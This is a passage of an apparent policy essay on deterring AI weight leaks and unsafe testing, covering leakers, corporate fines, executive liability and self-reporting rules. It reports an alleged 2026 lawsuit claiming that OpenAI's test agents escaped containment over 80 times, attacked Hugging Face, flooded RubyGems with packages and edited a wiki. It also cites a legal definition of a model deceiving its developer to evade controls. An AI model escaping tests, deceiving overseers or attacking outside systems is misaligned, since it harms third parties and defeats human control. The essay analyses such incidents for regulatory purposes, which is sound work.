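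Snowden argued that the government's treatment of William Binney and Thomas Drake only increases the "scale, scope, and skill" of later disclosures, in an answer reproduced in *Edward Snowden Q&A* (Jonjic-Beitter, 2013). Both men had raised concerns within the government about NSA surveillance. Armed agents raided Binney's home, and prosecutors charged Drake with crimes carrying up to 35 years in prison before settling for a misdemeanour. Snowden told Angwin, in *My Q&A with Edward Snowden about Binney and Big Data*, that Binney had done everything he could within the rules and that the agencies had punished him for it. Binney also thinks his experience influenced Snowden, according to the Government Accountability Project's *Veteran NSA Whistleblowers Internal Channels Failed Us, Snowden Did the Right Thing*.

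Snowden's behaviour fits his argument that punishing leakers is futile, though he had an obvious interest in making it. He took a large collection of documents and left the country before any of them were published. The threat of prison apparently changed how he leaked but did not stop him. A similar shift would be especially harmful with model weights. An engineer who expects no leniency has good reason to publish everything at once, from abroad, instead of showing a model to one outside expert.

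### The code on the T-shirts

The programmer Phil Zimmermann is a closer parallel to a believer in open AI. In 1991 he gave away PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email so well that governments would struggle to read it. The program soon spread abroad over the internet. American law at the time treated strong encryption as a munition, and in 1993 federal investigators began to examine whether Zimmermann had exported it illegally.

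Supporters paid into Zimmermann's legal defence fund. Activists mocked the export rules by putting a few lines of other encryption code in their email signatures and on T-shirts. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book, because the rules restricted exporting software on a disk but not a printed copy. The government closed its investigation in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann.

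The investigation failed to stop PGP from spreading, and it made Zimmermann famous. It may have increased the number of users, but this is harder to tell because the program was free and useful anyway. The investigation may also have frightened other programmers into keeping their work to themselves.

People could share a leaked model as a file with less effort than printing a book, even though a large model would not fit on a T-shirt and a trillion weights would fill a billion pages at a thousand numbers a page. Prosecutors could not realistically charge thousands of people who kept copies in protest. If the Sanders-Casar bill became law, mass possession of a banned model could make the ban look unenforceable.

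A proposed ban can prompt people to act before it passes. Phil Zimmermann later wrote that he released his encryption program, PGP, in 1991 because the Senate was considering a measure that would have required communications systems to let the government read messages, and he wanted people to have the program first. An engineer who believes in open models and expects Congress to ban them would have the same reason to release one quickly.

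### The people whom the threat stopped

Like Herbig's espionage data, these cases leave out the people whom the threat of punishment stopped. If the threat of prison had deterred 990 of 1,000 would-be leakers, a biographer could interview only the ten who leaked, and all ten would say the threat had not deterred them.

When Snowden leaked, about 1.4 million people held top secret clearances, and only a handful had given secrets to the press. Some of the others were surely tempted. In *Inside the Assassination Complex*, Snowden writes of colleagues who saw what he saw and "comply in silence". Ellsberg said in a 2018 interview that the Obama administration had prosecuted nine people for leaking, three times as many as all earlier administrations combined. Leaks continued, but nobody knows how many there would have been without those prosecutions.

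Backlash among a few people can still cancel deterrence among many. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model in a given year. Suppose instead that 50 of them believe in releasing it and each have a one-in-a-hundred chance. The chance of at least one leak is then about 77%. If a harsher law halved the other 950 people's chances but doubled the believers', that chance would still be about 77%. These figures are invented, and no study has measured either effect at an AI developer.

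### Believers in open release and worried staff

Two kinds of conviction could matter at AI developers, and they lead to different acts. Some engineers believe powerful models should be available to everyone so that a few companies do not control them, and releasing the weights achieves this directly. Others think their employer is endangering the public. Posting a dangerous model online would usually defeat their purpose, so they would have more reason to disclose test results or internal messages.

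People who believe in open release can lawfully move to a developer that publishes its models or wait for open models to catch up. Both options make leaking less attractive by improving the alternative, U₀ in Becker's formula. A law that banned all open release of advanced models would remove both options. A narrower law, limited to models that testers have found dangerous, would leave most believers a legal option and would be harder to portray as censorship.

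Worried staff became much more visible in the autumn of 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. In November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that some thought training should stop.

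This dissent shows that some people inside the companies hold strong convictions, but it is not evidence that any of them would leak weights. Coxon and Robinson resigned and spoke publicly, and the dissent Axios described was about keeping dangerous models from getting out.

A worried employee might still give a model to a government laboratory or an outside expert to prove that it is dangerous. That unauthorized weight release would do far less harm than posting the files online, so under marginal deterrence it should carry a lower penalty. If a court instead gave a long sentence to someone who had tried to warn the public, colleagues who already distrusted the company might begin to distrust the law too.

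### Why most dissenters do not leak

Most people who object to what their organisation is doing never break the law over it. Ellsberg said that very few people who think the public should know something decide that they must reveal it themselves, according to Index on Censorship's *Daniel Ellsberg*. He thought people would go along with almost anything "rather than be expelled from a group that they value".

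Informal sanctions can therefore deter people who are not afraid of prison. An engineer may be willing to go to jail but not to lose every friend in the field. This deterrent depends on whether those friends would disapprove. If most of a team believed that management was reckless, they might admire a colleague who leaked documents. They would probably be less forgiving of one who released a dangerous model, which could harm them and everyone else.

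Fair procedure can also reduce defiance. Tyler argues that people obey the law more because they consider the authorities legitimate than because they fear punishment, and that legitimacy depends mainly on whether officials listen, apply rules consistently, explain their decisions and treat people with respect. For example, men suspected of domestic violence were less likely to offend again if they felt the police had treated them fairly.

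A trial that Tyler cites gives this view some support. Weisburd and colleagues trained some officers in fair procedure and sent them to high-crime places, where crime fell by 14% compared with similar places whose officers had no such training. Fewer residents also saw the police as harassing people. Tyler reports that the police gained legitimacy too, but Weisburd and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in legitimacy, so it is unclear whether legitimacy explains the fall in crime.

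Tyler also warns that sanctions can weaken people's moral reasons for following a rule. In the standard example, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six Israeli day-care centres introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents treated the fine as the price of a service. They stayed high even after the centres dropped the fine. An AI team could likewise treat a modest fine for skipping a safety review as the price of skipping it.

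Fair treatment is unlikely to sway someone who thinks that an AI system may kill millions of people. But developers could still consult staff before adopting a rule on releases, answer safety objections with written reasons and hold executives to the same rules as engineers. Courts could let leakers explain their motives, and consider those motives and any effort to limit the harm when sentencing. At Ellsberg's trial, the judge did not let him answer when his lawyer asked why he had copied the papers.

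## Deterring the company itself

A court can take a company's money, order it to change how it works or close it down, but it cannot send the company to prison. Most AI penalties in law or before Congress fall on companies, so their effect depends on how much companies fear these three sanctions.

An engineer who sells model weights serves the sentence personally, but when a developer is fined for skipping a safety review, its shareholders pay. The managers who decided to skip the review may earn a bonus for launching on time and leave before any fine arrives. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If a $44 million fine reduced that value by the same amount, an executive with $1 billion of the company's stock would lose about $35,000.

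Companies also weigh a fine against the business they could lose to rivals. The Straits Times describes OpenAI falling behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, then recovering with new models and lower prices. Its revenue rose by nearly half in one quarter. When customers move this quickly, a developer that waits a month for approval could lose a lot of business to one that doesn't. A law that binds every developer in its jurisdiction reduces this loss, because they all have to wait, but it doesn't prevent losses to competitors elsewhere.

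### How large a fine should be

Economists have a simple rule for setting fines, which follows from Becker's work. The fine should equal the harm divided by the probability that the company has to pay:

F = H/p

Suppose careless testing causes $20 million of damage to other businesses, and the authorities detect and penalise one such breach in four. The rule sets the fine at $80 million. The company then expects to pay 25% of $80 million, or $20 million, for each breach, which equals the harm. It has reason to buy any precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents. A fine of only $20 million would lead it to act as if each breach did $5 million of damage. If the company also has to compensate its victims, the fine can be smaller, because the rule applies to the fine and compensation combined.

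A single fine cannot suit every violation, because the chance of detection varies so much. The authorities would notice almost any public launch without approval, but might notice only one in ten cases of unapproved internal use. For the same harm, the fine for internal use should be about ten times larger. Regulators also have little idea what the chance of detection is, since nobody knows how many violations go undetected.

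Under this rule, a company that gains more than the harm it causes will pay the fine and carry on, which the economists who developed the rule consider efficient. To stop an act altogether, a legislature must set the fine above the company's gain divided by p, the probability of a penalty. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If launching a model a month early without approval raised that month's revenue by 5%, the company would take in an extra $208 million. If we ignore the company's costs and assume a 50% chance of a penalty, the fine would have to exceed $417 million to make the early launch unprofitable, whereas the maximum fine for a first violation of New York's AI law is $1 million.

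### Harm that no company could pay for

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the covid-19 pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Suppose a company deployed a model without approval, and the model helped somebody cause a disaster of that size. Even if a penalty were certain, the rule would set the fine at $16 trillion, which is more than any company is worth. OpenAI's owners could lose at most their $1.25 trillion, or about 8% of the harm.

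This limit affects decisions made long before any disaster. Suppose a security measure costs $5 billion and lowers the chance of the disaster by one in a thousand. It would save the public $16 billion on average, but it would save the company's owners at most $1.25 billion, so they would lose money by buying it. Raising the fine to $100 trillion would not change this, because the company cannot pay more than it has.

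Even 8% overstates what the law would add, because a disaster on that scale would probably destroy most of the company's value without any fine. The $1.25 trillion also reflects profits that investors expect later, not cash the company holds. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". A ruinous judgment would end investors' hopes of profit before the government could collect much.

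The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for the risk they took, even if the damage turned out to be small. If a containment breach had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster, the expected harm was $1.6 billion, which a large developer could pay. But nobody knows the chance, and an expert who put it at one in a million would estimate the expected harm at $16 million. The Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation owed to the victim, which would rule out most such awards unless legislatures created a separate penalty.

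Regulators can more easily penalise a company for skipping a precaution than for a disaster that might follow. They can check whether it has tested its network isolation or is able to shut its model down, and fine it if not, without estimating how much damage a disaster would do. Compulsory insurance could also help, since an insurer would want to inspect the company's security before covering it. But insurers, like the company itself, could not pay for losses in the trillions.

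### What studies of companies have found

Researchers know much less about deterring companies than about deterring burglars. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched 41 databases and other sources for studies of how laws, punishments and regulators affect crimes committed on a company's behalf, and found 265 that qualified. The studies varied so much that the team could calculate an average effect for only 19 of 40 possible categories.

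The existence of a law was associated with modestly less offending by companies, but only in studies that compared companies or places at one point in time, which can't easily show whether the law or the lower offending came first. Punishments also tended to be associated with less offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and some interventions seemed to increase offending. Simpson and colleagues also found that older and less rigorous studies reported more deterrence, so some of the apparent benefit may come from weak methods.

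*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later and narrower analysis by the same researchers, combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections and the agency's resources, significantly deterred companies, though this result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures also had a significant effect.

Schell-Busey and colleagues compare these combinations to responsive regulation, an approach that Braithwaite helped develop. The regulator starts with advice and warnings, fines the company if it does not cooperate, and can finally take away its licence. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, called the analysis diligent but noted that the studies behind most of its tests had limits.

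The ranking is fragile. In the earlier review, regulatory policy had a consistent effect on individuals but not on companies. A regulator that uses several measures at once is also probably better funded and more determined, so some of the combination's apparent effect may come from the regulator's funding and determination. Still, neither review gives much support to the idea that companies will obey a law just because it carries large fines. The inspections in the Kill Switch Act could therefore matter more than the size of its fines.

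Fines had a much larger effect in a 2005 study of water pollution from American paper mills. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine in a state reduced the violation rate there by about two-thirds over the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because they had learned the regulator was willing to fine. Sanctions that cost no money, such as warning letters, had no detectable effect. In a later study, Shimshack and Ward found that even mills already within their legal limits cut their pollution further after fines elsewhere in the state.

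AI has only a few leading developers, and they follow one another's troubles closely, so a single fine might influence all of them. But the fine on paper mills made punishment more likely where the regulator could already usually detect violations, because mills had to measure their own discharges and report them regularly. AI developers have no comparable instrument that reports each time an agent leaves its test environment. Some of the fall in pollution may also have had other causes, if states that issued a fine were becoming stricter in other ways.

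### When a fine becomes a price

Gneezy and Rustichini had six Israeli day-care centres fine parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so paying the fine was cheaper than hiring one. Lateness rose at the six centres and did not change at four centres without a fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents learned from the fine how the centre would respond to lateness. Before it, a parent who was often late didn't know how the centre might react, and perhaps feared losing the child's place. Afterwards, the parent knew that the worst consequence was a fine of 10 shekels. The paper mills may instead have learned from a fine that the regulator was prepared to act and might do more next time. A small fine can therefore deter if offenders expect heavier penalties to follow, but it can encourage offending if they think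 it is the most they will face.

In 1984 the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished prices, which people pay to do what is permitted, from sanctions, which they suffer for doing what is forbidden. A fine works as a price when the company can predict it, gains more from the violation than it pays, and can then carry on as before. The $1 million maximum fine in California's SB 53 could easily become a price for a large developer, unless repeated violations led to harsher penalties.

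The size of a fine alone doesn't determine whether it deters a company. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for privacy violations, about 9% of its revenue the year before. Facebook's share price rose on news of the settlement, which suggests that investors were relieved to know the amount. They had expected a large fine and may have feared harsher restrictions on the business, so the rise doesn't mean that the fine was painless.

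Lawmakers can keep companies from treating a fine as the price of breaking the rules by raising it steeply for repeat violations, confiscating the profit and requiring the company to stop the activity until it has fixed the problem. In 2018, for example, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, from growing beyond its existing size until it improved its management. It lifted the cap only in 2025. A regulator could similarly limit the computing power a developer uses for training until the developer can show that its tests are secure.

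### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public by promising strict control of its tests while using a flawed environment to run models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and put growth ahead of safety.

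The complaint's caption cites two older California laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Hugging Face is one of several alleged victims. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the state also says that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and made about 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki.

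California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits and remove the alleged nuisance. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The defendants are OpenAI Group, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation.

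OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The state disagrees and alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

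Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents. That could be a reason to think the suit unfair, but the suit could still deter. If AI companies react as the paper mills did, a penalty against one would also make the others more careful.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. At $2,500 per violation, 80 losses of control would come to $200,000, and the about 17,600 separate actions by the attackers in Hugging Face's logs would come to $44 million. Either total would double if both defendants had to pay. These totals are illustrations, not forecasts. A court might well refuse to treat each automated action as a business practice, or might count misleading statements instead.

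California's courts decide case by case what counts as a single violation. In 1979 an appeals court refused to count every copy of a newspaper that carried a false advertisement, because the penalty could have exceeded $2.5 billion. But courts have counted many violations when a company aimed its message at a particular group. Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson* describes how a court found about 275,000 violations in a case over misleading information about surgical mesh and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or $344 million in total. An appeals court later cut the total by nearly $42 million.

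The table compares the two illustrations with other penalties, using OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion, or about $137 million a day. The daily fines are calculated for a violation lasting 30 days.

| Penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to earn this in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's suit, counting 80 losses of control | $200,000 | 2 minutes |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, minimum of $1 million a day | $30 million | 5 hours |
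| California's suit, counting 17,600 actions | $44 million | 8 hours |
| Kill Switch Act, $2 million a day | $60 million | 11 hours |
| Kill Switch Act, $20 million a day for defying an order | $600 million | 4 days |
| EU AI Act, 3% of annual turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

These penalties are heavier than they look compared with OpenAI's revenue, because the company spends more than it earns and would have to pay them with its investors' money. But most are still too small to outweigh a useful head start over a competitor.

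California's other demands may worry OpenAI more. The cost of removing a public nuisance has no fixed limit. In an earlier California case, three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards dealing with lead paint in homes. A court could also restrict OpenAI's tests. The company paused training of its most capable models from September 25 to October 1, according to Headwaters Wire, so it can evidently tolerate a short interruption. But an order that delayed a new model by several months could cost it far more than $44 million.

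In another case, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on November 12 to block all further development of frontier AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A judge may be more willing to require better monitoring than to stop development across the industry.

Any penalty could take years to arrive. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary knew by October 2012 that California was investigating its mesh products, and it was still appealing ten years later. For a company that discounts the future at 10% a year, a fine ten years away counts for 39% of its face value. An order that takes effect while the case continues avoids this delay.

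### Whether a government would dissolve an AI developer

The Sanders-Casar bill threatens companies with dissolution, which no developer could treat as a routine expense. The threat deters only if executives believe a government would carry it out.

The usual example is Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In March 2002 federal prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. A jury convicted the firm in June. It stopped auditing public companies that August, and almost all of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs. In 2005, after the firm's business was gone, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly.

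Arthur Andersen's sentence was a $500,000 fine, but the firm collapsed because its clients left. They began leaving before the verdict, since an auditor's business depends on trust and federal rules barred a convicted firm from auditing public companies. Most businesses are less vulnerable to a conviction. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff examined convictions of publicly traded companies from 2001 to 2010 and found no company that had failed because of its conviction. An AI developer whose customers mainly want a capable model might also survive a conviction.

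Andersen's collapse also made prosecutors more cautious. In the following years they increasingly let large companies avoid conviction by agreeing to pay a fine and reform. Judges can also be reluctant to dissolve an organization. When New York's attorney general tried to dissolve the National Rifle Association for misusing its funds, a judge threw out that part of the case in 2022, saying less drastic remedies were available.

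Dissolving a leading AI developer would put thousands of people out of work, disrupt businesses that rely on its models and help its competitors, including those in China. It could also create new security risks. The model weights would still exist, and somebody would have to guard, sell or destroy them while the staff who knew the systems best were losing their jobs. Those employees would have less to lose by leaking the weights and might hold a grudge.

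Governments are therefore unlikely to dissolve a major developer except after a disaster or open defiance, and executives probably know this. The threat of dissolution is more believable against a small company that exists mainly to build banned systems. For a large developer, a six-month ban on training or deploying models would be a milder penalty but perhaps a stronger deterrent, because a regulator might impose it.

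### Customers and investors

Andersen's clients punished it faster and more severely than the court did. Loss of reputation can punish other companies in the same way, but this depends on who suffers from the misconduct. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied how share prices reacted when British regulators announced penalties against financial companies. Companies whose misconduct had hurt customers or investors suffered reputational losses nearly nine times as large as their fines, while those whose misconduct had hurt other people suffered no detectable reputational loss.

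American research on pollution supports the same conclusion. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found in 2005 that companies caught breaking environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. Customers usually keep buying from a company whose pollution harms other people.

A containment breach is more like pollution. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company, most ChatGPT users lost nothing. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the quarter when it disclosed the attack, and investors were still buying its stock at a $1.25 trillion valuation in November. This does not prove that customers were indifferent, because sales might have risen faster without the attack. EconoTimes reports that revenue then levelled off and that quarterly results were nearly 20% below the company's own projections, but competition or late products could explain this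 just as well as the attack could.

The risk to a company's reputation may work better as a deterrent to careless security. A business customer that sends confidential documents to an AI developer has reason to worry if the developer cannot protect its own files. A leak of the weights would also give competitors a model that the developer spent a great deal to build. The company therefore already wants to prevent leaks, but it has no commercial reason to consider the harm that a leaked model could do to everyone else.

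Investors could make companies more careful by demanding evidence of good security before they buy shares. They will do so mainly if they expect the company to be penalized for its failures. Strong legal penalties, such as fines, damages and restrictions on training, could therefore increase the pressure from investors.

### Prison for executives

A company can pay its executives' legal bills, and sometimes their fines, but it cannot go to prison for them. The threat of prison therefore affects the people who make the decisions, even when the company lacks the assets to pay a judgment against it. Executives also have careers and reputations to lose, and they are used to assessing risks.

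There is little direct evidence. In a study published in 1996, the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students scenarios about corporate offences such as price-fixing. Students who thought an offence was seriously wrong were unwilling to commit it, whatever the risk. Among those with weaker moral objections, the threat of sanctions reduced the willingness to offend. Real executives face stronger pressures than students answering a questionnaire, and the study doesn't show how much more the threat of prison deters people who already fear dismissal and disgrace.

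Executives are hard to convict because responsibility is spread across a large organisation. In 2010 an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine killed 29 people. A jury convicted Don Blankenship, the chief executive of the mine's owner, of conspiring to violate safety rules, but acquitted him of more serious charges. He went to prison for a year, the maximum for the offence. Prosecutors had memos and recordings that showed how closely he managed the mine. They might find much less evidence against the head of an AI developer who had never heard of the test that went wrong.

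States can also sue executives for money. Florida's June 2026 civil suit names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case concerns ChatGPT's safety, not escaped agents. Such a penalty would be trivial for a very rich executive unless the court counted a great many violations.

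A modest prison term for knowingly bypassing a required approval would probably deter executives more than a higher fine on the company, since many of them now face no personal penalty. But the threat could fail with executives who believe that superhuman AI is a few years away and that they must build it first. They may care more about being first than about a trial that would begin after someone had already built it.

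Punishing executives for honest mistakes would be riskier. Capable people might refuse to run safety teams if one failed test could send them to prison, and executives might avoid asking questions whose answers could incriminate them. The law could avoid some of this by requiring a named executive to sign a statement before each hazardous test, confirming that staff had checked that the network was isolated and that somebody was watching the logs. Prosecutors would find it much easier to prove that this statement was false than to prove that the company had a careless culture.

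Since 2002, American chief executives have similarly had to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can get up to 20 years in prison. The first to stand trial on this charge, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 after arguing that his subordinates had deceived him. That defence would be harder to make if a statement about one test covered only facts that the executive could check on the day.

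## Concealment, self-reporting and whistleblowers

A heavier penalty gives people more reason to hide what they have done. In 2015 California began issuing driving licences to immigrants living in the country illegally. Before then, these drivers risked losing their cars, and perhaps being deported, if they stayed at the scene of an accident. Hans Lueders and colleagues found that the new licences reduced hit-and-run accidents by at least 7%. The total number of accidents hardly changed, so drivers seem to have become more willing to stay at the scene rather than safer on the road.

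A company whose model escapes from a test can conceal more than a driver can, because most of the evidence is in the company's own logs. It may also decide, long before anything goes wrong, how much evidence to collect.

### Why a company may avoid looking

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argued that punishing companies for their employees' crimes can discourage them from looking for those crimes. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) explains why. Monitoring deters some employees, which reduces the company's expected fines. But it also creates records that investigators can subpoena, which makes the remaining violations more likely to be discovered. If those records raise expected fines by more than deterrence lowers them, the company saves money by not monitoring.

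In their example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the government detects one violation in five. The company therefore expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the government detects half of the violations, so the company expects to pay 1.5 fines plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine does not help, because monitoring increases the expected fines by $5 million when the fine is $10 million per violation and by $50 million when it is $100 million.

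The result depends on how much monitoring deters violations. If only one employee still broke the law, the company would expect to pay half a fine and have good reason to monitor. Theft fell by about 22% in the restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions. If monitoring reduced violations at an AI developer by the same proportion, new logs would increase its expected fines whenever they raised the chance of official detection by more than 28%.

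Fines are better at encouraging measures that only prevent violations. Isolating a test network makes escapes rarer but creates no evidence of those that still happen. Software that reads a model's reasoning does create such evidence, and OpenAI was not running it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. There is no sign that OpenAI was trying to avoid liability, but a fine for every detected escape would give developers more reason to leave such software off. The problem is smaller for stolen weights, because a developer has commercial reasons to find out who is copying its model.

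Arlen and Kraakman recommend a high fine, with a reduction for companies that monitor their staff, investigate problems and report them. Suppose that in their example the ordinary fine is $10 million and monitoring costs $1 million. The company would then monitor if that cut its fine for each detected violation to less than $6 million. Arlen and Kraakman would not reduce the fine to zero, because a company that paid nothing would have too little reason to avoid risky activities.

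### What a confession should cost

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much to charge an offender who confesses. Suppose the chance of detection is 10% and the fine is 100. An offender who stays silent expects to pay 10, so a risk-neutral offender will report if the penalty for reporting is below 10. In general, offenders report when

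r < p·s

where r is the penalty for reporting, p is the chance of detection and s is the penalty for those who stay silent and get caught.

If the regulator sets r just below 10, it loses almost no deterrence, because anyone deciding whether to offend still expects to pay about 10. It also saves money, because it no longer has to inspect those who confess. With 1,000 companies, 200 of them offenders, the regulator would need 100 inspections to give each company a 10% chance of being inspected. If the 200 offenders confessed, 80 inspections would give the other 800 the same chance.

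A confession saves more investigative work when investigators know about an offence but not who committed it. If model weights appeared online and 1,000 employees had access to them, a confession would make it unnecessary to investigate the other 999. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount for confessing should be largest when the police have little evidence, and should shrink as they gather more. Threatening prison only for those who stay silent can also encourage confessions without imprisoning many people.

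This approach fits the earlier rule for corporate fines. In the example where careless testing caused $20 million of damage and carried an $80 million fine, a company that reported its own breach would pay just under $20 million, roughly the damage it caused. An early report might also reduce the damage, for example by letting the victim change its passwords.

A weakness of the model is that offenders act on the chance of detection they perceive. A company that believes the chance is 2% will stay silent, because reporting brings a penalty of 10 and silence an expected penalty of only 2. A company also cannot report a breach it has not noticed, so a discount for reporting does little unless the company has a separate reason to look for breaches.

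### Cartels and pilots

The best-studied discounts are for cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has automatically spared the first member to confess before an investigation begins. Researchers can't easily tell whether this deters cartels, because they can't count the undetected ones. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, instead modelled how the number of cartels discovered should change over time. If leniency works, that number should rise at first as members confess, then fall below its old level as fewer cartels form. US cases over 20 years fit this pattern.

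Miller's results are consistent with better detection and deterrence, but they come from one reform in one country, and other changes in enforcement could have contributed. A paper for an OECD (2022) forum cites an estimate that the American programme raised the probability of punishing a cartel by about 65%. By contrast, the economist Steffen Brenner found no evidence that the European Union's first programme, introduced in 1996, made collusion harder. The OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) reports that applications in its member jurisdictions fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. Companies may have become less willing to confess, or they may have had less to confess.

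Cartel leniency relies on each member's fear that another will confess first. A developer whose model has escaped has no fellow conspirator, but its employees, its testing contractor and the victim may all know something about the escape. If the company could get a reduced penalty for self-reporting only until one of them told the authorities, it would have a reason to report quickly.

Aviation is a closer parallel to accidental breaches. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

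The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 so that pilots and others could report near misses. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or licence suspension for anyone who filed a report within ten days.

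The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached. The waiver also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

People have filed more than two million reports, but this does not show how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons. There is better evidence that protection makes people willing to report. After Denmark promised in 2001 not to punish air traffic controllers for honest mistakes they reported, annual reports rose from about 15 to more than 900.

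A similar system could collect reports of near misses from AI engineers, such as a test that ran for a day with an open internet connection. Engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend, so their employer's promise not to dismiss them would matter most.

### When each report counts as a violation

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Delaney and colleagues note that the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an escape that only damages another company's computers. The law keeps reports out of public records but does not bar the state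 from using them against the developer.

If a law fined developers $1 million for each escape and treated every report as an admission, reporting an escape would cost $1 million. If outsiders had a 10% chance of discovering the escape on their own, hiding it would cost $100,000 on average. A developer that knew of 80 escapes would therefore expect to save $72 million by hiding them all. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges more than 80 losses of control and accuses the company of withholding records. If the court counted each loss of control as a violation, other developers might become less willing to keep or share such records.

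The AI Incident Reporting Act would reduce this problem in two ways. First, it would penalize developers for each day they stay silent. At the maximum rate, hiding an escape for 30 days would cost $60 million if the government found out, or $6 million on average with a 10% chance of discovery. Second, it would limit how a report could be used against the developer, which would make reporting less risky. The government could still punish the underlying incident using information it obtained independently, such as the victim's logs. Lawyers would probably argue over whether information counts as independent when investigators first heard of the incident from the report.

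The AI Kill Switch Act gives offenders less assurance that confessing will reduce their fine. It lists voluntary disclosure of a violation among several factors that officials must consider when they set a fine. Offenders in Kaplow and Shavell's model confess because they know in advance what they will pay, but under this bill the reduction could be anything from nothing to almost the whole fine.

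Neither bill fully solves the problem that Arlen identified. The reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that never searches its logs the way Anthropic eventually did will have little to report. Requiring regular searches would be more reliable than depending on companies to volunteer them. American power plants already face a rule of this kind. They must report key pollutants hourly, and they pay a penalty if they have no working system for doing so (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025, *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*).

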